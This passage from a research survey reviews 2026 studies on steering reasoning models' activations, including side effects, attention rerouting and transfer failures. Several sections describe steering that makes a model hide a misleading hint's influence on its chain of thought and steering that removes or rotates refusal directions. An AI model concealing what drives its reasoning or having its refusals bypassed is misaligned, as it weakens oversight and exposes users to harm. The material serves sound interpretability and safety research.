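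SAE-Steering corrected about 7 percentage points more of the wrong solutions than "wait" alone, which the paper describes as a 7 percent improvement in accuracy. The gain in overall accuracy would be smaller. The Llama model got 495 of 4,000 attempts at MATH-500 wrong, so correcting another 12 percent of them would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. Qwen got 141 wrong, and its overall accuracy would rise by about 0.2 points. On AIME 2025, where both models fail more often, the gains would be about 3.4 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen.

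Even these figures hold only if the same treatment would not make correct answers wrong. In normal use nobody knows which solutions are wrong, and restarting a correct one could introduce an error. A fresh attempt at each problem would also be a useful baseline, because a model that fails once may well succeed the next time.

### Getting more from repeated attempts

Many systems already make fresh attempts. They sample several solutions and have a verifier pick one, which helps only if at least one is right. Reasoning models tend to repeat the same approach, so extra attempts often add little. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, steer each attempt towards steps that make progress. Their method, SPS, prepares a bank of vectors from 200 mathematics problems:

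1. The model solves each problem, and the researchers find the paragraph breaks where it is least certain of the next token.
2. At each of these breaks, the model proposes 32 possible next steps. GPT-5.6 labels the ones that make clear progress and the ones that are wrong or unproductive.
3. For each good step, they subtract the average activation of the bad steps at the same break from the good step's own average.
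4. They group the breaks into 8 to 10 regions with similar activations, and average the differences in each region into 4 to 8 vectors.

When the model reaches an uncertain break in a new problem, SPS finds the region nearest the model's current state, picks one of that region's vectors at random, and adds it until the next break. This keeps the vector suited to the current state while making the attempts differ.

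The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Any of four" counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. LED, the strongest of the other methods, adds variety by drawing on the predictions of intermediate layers.

| Model | Single attempt, plain | Single attempt, SPS | Any of four, plain | Any of four, LED | Any of four, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 69.7% |
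| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

A user would need a verifier that always recognised the right answer to get the full any-of-four gain. The single-attempt gain of about 4 points needs no verifier and is the best evidence from this group of methods that controlling the reasoning path produces more right answers.

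However, much of the improvement comes from a small number of problems. Three of the six benchmarks are competitions with 30 problems each. For Qwen3-4B, these three account for about four fifths of the any-of-four gain, which amounts to 11 more problems solved out of 90. On the three larger benchmarks, the gain was 1.2 to 3.7 points. Outside mathematics, the reported relative gains over the best alternatives were only 1 to 2 percent.

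Drawing a different instruction for each attempt, such as to answer as a scientist would, did not produce the same variety. Any-of-four accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary sampling. Matching the vector to the model's current state mattered more than any other part of SPS. Without it, any-of-four accuracy fell by up to 5 percent in relative terms. VERS gained nothing from choosing when to steer, so the direction of steering may matter more than its timing.

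The published SPS formula adds a vector of length 0.5 to 1, which is puzzlingly short. In Qwen3-1.7B, SPS acts at layer 20, the same layer as VERS, where Vitenko found that activations have an average length of about 900. Models absorb small disturbances well, so a push about a thousandth as long as the activation should do almost nothing. The formula most likely leaves out a scaling factor, which anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know.

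### Steering towards an honest chain of thought

Some researchers want to control a chain of thought so that people can rely on it when they check a model's behaviour. A small study, done over a couple of days and posted on a forum in 2026, tried this. In the first of two experiments, the author fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B to write irrelevant reasoning before a correct answer, then computed a vector from the difference in mean activations between the fine-tuned and original models. Subtracting this vector at the start of the reasoning made the reasoning relevant again, but adding it to the original model did almost nothing. The vector could undo a habit that fine-tuning had just created, which is easier than correcting one the model developed on its own.

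The second experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model and questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. With strong steering in one direction, the model either answered correctly or mentioned the hint early in its reasoning. Steering in the other direction delayed the mention, and the model often gave a wrong answer with no reference to the hint's influence.

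The vector came from only about 50 examples of each kind, on similar questions, and language models helped label the responses. Some steered text in the first experiment was ungrammatical or repetitive. The study is a reason to run a larger test, but very weak evidence that steering makes reasoning more honest.

### Steering compared with asking

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares steering and instructions on five kinds of task: following a formatting rule, deciding when to use a software tool, solving mathematics problems, shortening solutions, and judging whether an action on a computer is safe.

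The study compared six steering methods. Four add a fixed vector to the residual stream: a difference in means, the first principal component of the activations, the first principal component of paired differences, or the weights of a probe. The fifth shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. The sixth adds an SAE feature and was tested only on Gemma.

Each cell below gives the score without steering, with an instruction, and with the best steering method for that row. Choosing the best method separately for each row biases the comparison in favor of steering.

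| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a formatting rule, % | 3.2, 95.6, 39.3 | 0.5, 90.9, 28.0 | 0.5, 89.9, 34.0 |
| First tool decision right, % | 32.0, 40.5, 42.0 | 25.7, 41.0, 29.2 | 38.7, 65.7, 46.3 |
| Decision and follow-up right, % | 13.0, 24.5, 18.3 | 2.0, 20.8, 4.0 | 20.5, 45.3, 26.5 |
| Whole conversation with tools right, % | 8.3, 9.5, 10.5 | 3.0, 4.7, 7.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 |
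| MATH-500 accuracy, % | 81.4, 79.3, 84.3 | 48.6, 52.1, 51.8 | 50.4, 47.9, 51.1 |
| AMC 2023 accuracy, % | 60.0, 57.5, 60.0 | 25.0, 22.5, 35.0 | 12.5, 7.5, 15.0 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy, % | 10.0, 20.0, 26.7 | 6.7, 6.7, 10.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Reasoning shortened by, % | 0, 41.5, 3.2 | 0, 29.6, 22.8 | 0, 38.4, 2.3 |
| Safety judgement right, % | 37.2, 46.9, 48.3 | 34.7, 51.1, 46.1 | 33.8, 48.9, 51.1 |

Instructions control formatting much better than steering does, even though the researchers gave steering an advantage by choosing its settings on the test questions. One rule was to end every answer with "Hope this helps!", and no steering method achieved this even once. A fixed vector can't limit its effect to the end of an answer.

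Steering does better on mathematics, but the gains are small. The vectors came from comparing GPT-5.1's correct solutions with the model's own. On MATH-500, they added between 2 and 9 right answers out of 280. One method raised Qwen's AIME score from 3 to 8 right answers out of 30 but did not raise its AMC score. In Llama, the same method gave the best AMC score but lowered the AIME score.

All the safety scores are poor. Most of the actions were safe, so a model that always answered "safe" would have scored 65, 75 and 86 percent on the Qwen, Llama and Gemma test sets, well above every method in the table.

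The instruction shortened solutions the most in all three models. Steering came close only in Llama, where the method that shortened solutions by 22.8 percent also lowered accuracy from 50.6 to 33.8 percent. With the instruction, accuracy was 47.2 percent.

These results look much worse for steering than those of VERS or Manifold Steering, probably because the models were not writing long chains of thought. The length test switched off Qwen's long reasoning, which left little rechecking to remove. Qwen3-8B's score of 10 percent on AIME 2024 also suggests that it was not reasoning at length, because the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 71 percent in the SPS experiments with long reasoning switched on. RealControlBench is a fair test of steering as a general substitute for instructions, but it provides little evidence about long reasoning.

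### Imitating an instruction

In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte studied how an instruction changes activations in ways that a steering vector does not. They ran a model on the same response with and without the instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations at each token. The instruction strongly changed the activations at some tokens and barely changed them at others. They therefore trained one direction whose strength depends on the token, as with the late-layer vectors that copied a trained model. Unlike in those vectors, the strength has no upper limit. They trained only on responses in which the instruction worked, either to reproduce the instruction's effect on activations or to make those responses more likely.

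With one such direction in every layer, the method matched or beat instructions at giving models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a personality trait such as sycophancy, at equal coherence. It also beat instructions on AxBench, scoring 1.12 against 1.08 in Gemma 2 9B. With a direction in only one layer, it fell short of instructions on both benchmarks. Varying the strength by token doesn't always help. In Gemma 2 9B, a fixed vector trained the same way at one layer scored 0.90, the same as the adjustable one.

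Formatting instructions were harder. The table shows how often each model obeyed them.

| Model | Instruction | Steering, one layer | Steering, all layers | Instruction and one-layer steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 72.5% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 71.9% | 93.1% |

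For several types of instruction, training barely moved the steered activations closer to those the instruction produced. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer cannot represent these types. Some instructions also contain a detail that varies, such as whether to write two sections or three. The method learns one direction for the whole type, so it cannot specify the number. An instruction to check a result by a particular method would present the same difficulty.

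Steering may be more useful when added to the instruction. The last column shows that this raised obedience by 7 to 24 points, although coherence fell by up to 6 points on a 100-point scale. None of these tests involved long reasoning. A natural next step would be to ask a reasoning model for a concise solution while applying VERS, then compare the result with each method alone at equal length.

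## What else changes when reasoning is steered?

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too, and it can make the model worse at finding facts, solving problems and writing fluently. Restricting the intervention to a few directions reduces the damage from disturbing unrelated parts of the activation. It doesn't help when two behaviours depend on the same directions, when the vector draws attention away from important tokens, or when an input responds in the opposite way to most others. Most measurements come from short answers, so it is uncertain how large these side effects are in long chains of thought.

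### Behaviours that share directions

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured how removing the subspace for one behaviour affects others. They tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, mainly on five kinds of request that a model might refuse, such as requests for pirated material or help with scams. Their method has four steps:

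1. Run the model on each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, and subtract the last token's activations.
2. Run PCA on all these differences together and find the two components that best track the model's preference between the answers "REFUSE" and "COMPLY".
3. Remove these two decision directions from the differences.
4. For each kind of request, keep the two largest remaining components as its subspace.

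The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5.

To measure side effects, Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for one kind of request from the activations and recorded how much the model's preference between refusing and complying changed. The table gives averages over the last 12 layers, in nats.

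| Model | Overlap | Effect on the same kind | Effect on other kinds | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The other kinds of request changed more than 90 percent as much as the intended one. Overlap predicted these side effects poorly. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, while others had strong effects despite low overlap. In Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between overlap and effect was about 0.35, so overlap accounts for roughly 12 percent of the variation. The correlation was 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a different pattern. These figures may overstate the relationship because they pool all layers. Overlap and side effects both grow in the later layers, so depth alone could make them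 correlate.

Side effects were larger when the removed subspace lay close to the decision directions, probably largely because of the study's design. Sharma and colleagues measured overlap after removing the decision directions, but their intervention removed the original subspace, which can still contain those directions. All five kinds of request end in the same choice between refusing and complying, so removing directions behind that choice should affect all five.

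In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the responses for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 when steering in random directions.

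About 64 percent of the variation in these side effects followed a single pattern, in which responses became either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or terser. Anyone steering a model to reason more briefly should therefore check whether it also explains less to the user.

Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. One reason is that a pair of vectors has a single similarity score, but the side effects depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent did so in opposite ways. In the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

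This can happen because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the one along which later layers read it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and

strength of A = x − y

strength of B = x + y

Suppose two behaviours, A and B, have steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the vector for A raises both behaviours by 1, while adding the vector for B raises B by 1 and lowers A by 1. Both vectors have side effects, even though they are at right angles and we would expect none from their similarity.

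Ong and colleagues' forecasting method allows for this difference. They use unsteered text to estimate how a change at the steered layer will carry through to a later layer, then apply a probe for each behaviour at that later layer. The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of the cases it flagged as major side effects.

### When better reasoning is a preference for one answer

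A side effect can also look like an improvement. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered that every statement followed, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. For example, it accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob".

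One steering vector was the difference in means between successful and failed answers, added at a late layer. When tested only on the contradictions, it corrected every answer. On problems the model had already been solving, it cut accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions. The vector had shifted the model toward the contradiction label regardless of the problem. A vector from PCA failed in the same way.

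Testing a vector on problems that have the opposite answer and that the model already solves would reveal this damage. Tests on unrelated subjects would miss it, because the model never needs the word "contradiction" there. The logical subspace described earlier should be tested the same way, since some of its gains could come from a general tendency to commit to a conclusion.

Some plausible side effects don't appear. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to acknowledge misleading cues in a question. The models hid their reliance on the cues less often but relied on them about as often as before, although steering could have increased that reliance by making the cues more prominent.

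### How a vector redirects attention

An attention head decides how much each earlier token matters by comparing two kinds of vector. The current token produces a query q, and each earlier token j produces a key kⱼ. The token's score is q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of these lists of numbers, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If we add λr to the query, the score of token j changes by

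λ(r·kⱼ)/√d

Because the keys differ, steering changes the tokens' attention scores by different amounts, and the head shifts its attention towards tokens whose keys point along r. An equal change to every score would leave the attention weights unchanged. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) calls this shift attention rerouting.

A modest change in attention scores can shift a lot of attention. Suppose the token that states a price has a score of 4 and twenty other tokens each have a score of 0. That token gets 73 percent of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 2 relative to the others, it gets 27 percent.

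In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an attention head typically gives 80 percent of its attention to fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens, which Luo and colleagues call the focus tokens. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. In one maths problem, the steered model wrote that the cost of a pizza was missing, although the problem included it.

Preventing every change in attention would also prevent the steering, since a vector added to queries acts only through attention. Luo and colleagues' remedy, SKOP, blocks only the harmful changes:

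1. On sample problems, subtract the keys of other tokens from the keys of focus tokens.
2. For each head, find the directions that hold 90 percent of the squared length of these differences.
3. Remove the steering vector's components along those directions, but only in the 20 percent of heads where the vector would most disturb the focus tokens' scores.

Manifold Steering uses a small subspace to decide what to keep, whereas SKOP uses one to decide what to discard.

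The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A judge model scored power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Vector in the residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Vector in the queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
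| Vector in the queries, with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Angular Steering | 2.13 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 60.5 |

SKOP barely weakened the steering, but it reduced the loss on GSM8K from 53 points to 9. The other rows are harder to compare because Luo and colleagues set each method's strength to maximise the target behaviour, without regard to the damage. The residual-stream vector might do much better at a lower strength.

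SKOP also preserved more of the model's ability to find a fact hidden in a long text during steering with a formatting vector. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8 percent without steering, 72.6 percent with the query vector and 88.2 percent with SKOP. A model faces a similar task when its reasoning depends on a result from thousands of tokens earlier.

However, most steering of reasoning acts on the residual stream, where a vector changes keys, values and MLP inputs as well as queries. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work, so we don't know how much of the damage to long reasoning comes from rerouting attention.

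### Rotating activations within a plane

Angular Steering changes an activation's direction without changing its length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, choose a plane with two directions b₁ and b₂ at right angles, and rotate the part of the activation inside it to a chosen angle θ:

h − Ph + ‖Ph‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

If an activation is h = (2, 1, 2) and the plane is the first two coordinates, its projection onto the plane has length 2.24. Rotating the projection to 90 degrees changes the activation to (0, 2.24, 2), which still has length 3 and the same third coordinate.

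Vu and Nguyen mainly steered refusal. The first direction of their steering plane, b₁, was a difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They computed such a vector at every layer and used PCA on these vectors to find the plane's second direction. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁.

They compared this fixed plane with the plane containing the current activation and b₁, in which ordinary addition and removal move the activation. The table gives the perplexity of responses from three of their six models. The last two columns each give the average over the full circle of angles, followed by the highest value.

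| Model | No steering | Fixed plane | Plane through the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1, 2.7 | 4.8, 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4, 15.7 | 15.3, 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2, 2.3 | 8.3, 35.1 |

The same contrast appeared on shortened versions of six benchmarks, including GSM8K. Rotation in the fixed plane left accuracy roughly unchanged at most angles, while rotation in the plane through the activation sharply reduced it except near 90 degrees. The main exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy between 160 and 280 degrees even in the fixed plane.

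I think the size of the change explains most of this. A plane through the activation contains the whole activation, so rotating the activation to 0 degrees turns it into a multiple of b₁ and erases everything else. Rotating to 90 degrees removes only the component along b₁ and rescales the rest, which is consistent with the recovery at that angle. The fixed plane presumably contains a small part of each activation, and rotation leaves the rest unchanged. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of preserving most of the activation, but not that this plane is especially good at avoiding effects on other behaviours. The choice of plane does matter for control, since rotating in a random plane hardly affected refusal in five of the six models.

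Rotation doesn't prevent all damage either. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Angular Steering lowered the GSM8K score by 15 points and steered less strongly than most of the other methods.

Sharma and colleagues chose two-dimensional subspaces because larger ones had more side effects and single directions had weaker effects on the target behaviour. Fewer dimensions may therefore reduce side effects partly by steering less. One could test this by adjusting the strength for each number of dimensions until the target behaviour changed equally, then comparing the side effects.

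### Which methods do the most damage?

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods at many steering strengths on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method must bring a given concept into answers to ordinary requests. The paper's October 2026 test suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. One scores how clearly the concept appears, and eleven cover side effects, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Three cover transfer to new languages and dependence on the training examples.

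Methods that compute a direction without training it, such as differences in means, PCA and sparse-autoencoder features, generally did the most damage for a given effect, and trained interventions did less. Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction also caused larger side effects on average. In the larger model, the all-layer version of the method that imitates instructions raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 and worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12 percent of their range.

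The table shows how some methods scored in new languages with the smaller model. Each cell gives the English score, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Trained direction, adjustable strength, all layers | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
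| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.35, 0.52 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The difference-in-means vector worked equally well in the new languages, but its losses more than doubled, so testing only whether it still worked would have made it look robust.

These results matter for reasoning because many vectors used to steer it are differences in means. But the damage could be quite different for reasoning. Adding an unrelated concept to an answer inevitably makes it somewhat less relevant, while a vector that reduces rechecking doesn't conflict with the task in this way. The mathematics test also used only the easiest level of MATH problems.

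### Why one vector helps some inputs and harms others

Steering can improve results on average and still have the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, with each dataset covering one behaviour. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

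For a small push, the change in preference for the intended answer on an input x is approximately

αg(x)·v

where g(x) records how sensitive that preference is to each entry of the activation. If g(x)·v is 3, 1 and −1 for three questions, the average is a healthy 1, but the third question moves the wrong way. A larger α makes the third result worse.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked less reliably when the differences between paired activations in the training examples pointed in varied directions, and when the training activations with and without the behaviour overlapped along the steering vector. When the differences vary, their average represents each of them poorly. Similarly, one fixed vector can't supply corrections that vary from token to token.

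These signs predict which datasets are hard to steer, but not which questions will go wrong. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that activation differences alone cannot predict which questions will go wrong. For each input, they define an axis from the model's current state to one in which it expresses the target concept. A steering vector has one component along this axis and another perpendicular to it. They picture the space around the axis as a cylinder divided into sectors. The perpendicular component speeds up the shift towards the concept when it points into some sectors and hinders it in others.

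We can't identify the sectors from the axis alone, because a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose three concepts lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. A difference of (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone, and the same sideways push might help in one case and hinder in the other.

Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-chat. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, it took a higher steering strength both to make the concept appear and to make the text incoherent. The sideways part evidently does more than add noise. But shrinking it also shortens the whole vector, which could explain both results even if there is no cylinder.

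The hypothesis also predicts that two inputs with similar axes can respond differently. In Gemma, the similarity of two inputs' axes had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity of the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if the strength at which a concept first appears were largely random. Repeating the measurement on the same inputs would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

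### A direction that stopped working in a reasoning model

Liu and Sreedhar reported at ICML 2026 that a direction can lose its effect between closely related models (*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*). They wrote 470 items covering 11 cognitive biases, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The lure rate is how often a model gives the tempting biased answer.

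Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a lure rate of 33.2 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built from the same base model. For the three categories in which the models were most vulnerable, Liu and Sreedhar trained a probe on activations from before the model starts its answer, then added the probe's direction throughout the response.

In the instruction-tuned model, the lure rate rose steadily from 31 percent at a steering strength of +5 to 69 percent at −5, with no incoherent answers. Steering the reasoning model at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, moved the lure rate by only about 5 points, with no consistent trend, even though the model still had plenty of bias to change and a probe could still read the distinction from its activations.

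The intervention may have been too weak. In one follow-up test, a similar intervention barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues' vector did transfer between reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters, but they scaled it from length 1 to length 100, which is 20 times the largest strength used here. The two strengths aren't strictly comparable, because activations differ in length between models.

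Timing is another possible explanation. The direction came from activations recorded before any reasoning, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Liu and Sreedhar found that the separation between biased and unbiased cases changed over the chain of thought, so a fixed direction might suit only part of it. They also say their result doesn't rule out control by stronger, adaptive or nonlinear methods.

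The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained also transferred well between some related models and badly between others. One could investigate the failure in R1-Distill-Llama-8B by setting the steering strength relative to the magnitude of the model's activations and recomputing the direction at several points in the chain of thought. If neither restored control, the most likely explanation would be that the reasoning model still represents the bias but that direction no longer affects its answer.
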